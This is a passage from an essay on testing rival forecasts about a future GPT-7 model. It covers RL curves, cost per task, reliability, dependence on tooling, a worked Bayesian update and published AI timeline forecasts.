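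A flat RL curve means little unless the developer predicted beforehand how high it would go. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, came close to making such a prediction in 2025. He had seen a reasonable case that much more RL and successful large training runs could bring very fast progress, perhaps a 50% time horizon of 8 hours by August. GPT-5 and its rivals fell well short. Progress that year was perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, with no very large jump, so Greenblatt revised his expectations. A developer could make a similar prediction for a single run by publishing a target and a compute budget at the start. If the curve flattened below the target, that would support Ord's view, unless repeating the run on a better base model raised the ceiling.

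To test Ord's claim on price, researchers should compare what GPT-7 and GPT-6 Astra cost per completed task on the same hard tasks. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Sol matches Astra at about 15% of the cost per task, 75 days after Astra came out. People will cite that saving, but it doesn't test Ord's claim, which concerns the best model available.

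A reader's comment on Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* suggests checking whether the cost of running the models doubles faster than their time horizon does. Suppose the horizon doubles every four months and the cost every three. After a year the model handles tasks 8 times as long at 16 times the cost, so each hour of human work it replaces costs twice as much. Total spending wouldn't work for this test, because it also rises when people give the models more to do. That may be why the median OpenAI researcher's daily use of agents rose 62% from September to October, to $2,400 at list prices.

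Training costs matter too. Naam reports that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano could attribute much of Anthropic's recent acceleration to faster growth in spending and other inputs. If GPT-7 were on trend but had cost twenty times as much to train as Astra, Ord would have a good case on the economics.

**Reliability** is probably the best test of the sceptics' claim that the scores mislead. If time horizons on real work still rose with ECI as they used to, a 14-point gain would lengthen the 16-minute horizon that Naam estimates for OpenAI's agents to nearly two hours. If GPT-7 gained 14 points and the agents' horizon stayed below half an hour, it would be hard to argue that the index measures what employers care about. OpenAI would also need to publish success rates for short tasks, because the 16-minute figure is currently an extrapolation.

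In a simpler test, described in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of ECI, met the standard the institute sets for employees. If GPT-7 passed, that would be strong evidence of improvement, because few developers are likely to train for the office routine of one research institute. Another failure would be weaker evidence against improvement, since a model can get much better and still fall short.

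Marcus's position depends on how much of its lead GPT-7 keeps without special software. Suppose GPT-7 beats Astra by 20 points when both have every tool, and by 16 when both have only a basic harness. It would have kept 80% of its lead, and Marcus would have to explain where the 16 points came from. If it kept only 4 points, he would be mostly right. The test must not be close to saturation, because that alone would shrink the lead.

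OpenAI could help without giving away much by disclosing whether GPT-7 still learns to predict the next token, whether RL follows, and whether its parameters keep changing after release. If the parameters do keep changing, Sutton and Sutskever could fairly say that any gain came from the sort of change they had asked for. If OpenAI discloses none of this, part of the question will remain open even if every score is public.

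### A worked example

Suppose someone starts with the beliefs in the first column of numbers below. All the numbers are invented, and the example treats the four positions as mutually exclusive, although Ord and Sutskever could both be right. GPT-7 then comes out twelve months after Astra and scores 180, which is on trend. A few weeks later, OpenAI reports that its agents still can't reach 80% reliability on real tasks longer than half an hour.

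Bayes' rule updates the probability of each position by multiplying it by the probability of the new observation if that position is right, then rescaling the results to add up to 100%.

| Position | Belief at the start | Chance of an on-trend score | Belief after the score | Chance of poor reliability | Belief after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large gains continue | 40% | 75% | 52% | 25% | 31% |
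| Each gain costs far more | 25% | 25% | 11% | 40% | 10% |
| Another method needed | 20% | 60% | 21% | 75% | 37% |
| Credit to the surroundings | 15% | 60% | 16% | 60% | 22% |

For the first row, 0.40 × 0.75 is 0.30. The four products add up to 0.5725, and 0.30 is 52% of that.

The score counts heavily against Ord's position but hardly affects the other two sceptical ones. The reliability result then lowers belief in the optimists' position below where it started, even though GPT-7 had met their forecast. If the agents had passed the half-hour mark, belief in continued large gains would have risen to 68%.

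The calculation assumes that the score and the reliability result are independent once we know which position is right. They probably aren't, because a model that does unusually well on one may do well on the other. Someone using real numbers should estimate the chance of seeing both results together. It would also help to write the estimates down before the release, so that the results can't influence them.

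### Existing forecasts

The most detailed recent forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, but they are about the automation of research. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's director, moved his median forecast for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. The Automated Coder is the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) changed the dates little in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, but looked for alternatives to METR's time horizon as a basis for them. Nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite one would be enough.

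In their November forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, meaning AI so useful that a company would rather fire all its human researchers than employ only the best humans and have no AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown.

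The forecasters' biggest reason for changing their forecast was METR's report on Anthropic. They take it to mean that AI speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even under their most aggressive model, the chance of that happening by November was less than 4%. Simple extrapolations now suggest that the Superhuman AI Researcher will arrive between July 2027 and mid-2028. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, thezvi agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of such a system in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

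These forecasts share much of their evidence, so their agreement is weaker support than it seems. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes one sceptic who says METR's heavily redacted report "is missing too much". Ajeya Cotra of METR, who is very worried, agrees that the debate urgently needs more and better evidence.

Even a perfect forecast of the Superhuman AI Researcher wouldn't answer the question about GPT-7. A company could build such a system and never sell it, or the system could arrive in December 2027, three months after an unremarkable GPT-7. It might also use a new training method. Conversely, GPT-7 could gain 14 points on schedule and still be far from able to replace OpenAI's researchers.

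The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a wider range of opinion by asking a panel of AI specialists and experienced forecasters about benchmarks, adoption and economic effects, often years or decades ahead. The answers help judge how quickly AI will change the economy, but they don't isolate one generation of models or the method that produced it.

Metaculus, a public forecasting site, has two well-known questions about general AI with unusually concrete conditions. For "weakly general" AI, one system must pass a Turing test, do well on a language puzzle and the mathematics section of an American college entrance exam, and learn the old video game Montezuma's Revenge. The stricter question also requires a robot to assemble a model car. GPT-7 could be 20 points better than Astra without bringing the robot requirement any closer to being met, because OpenAI doesn't plan to sell the model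 with a robot.
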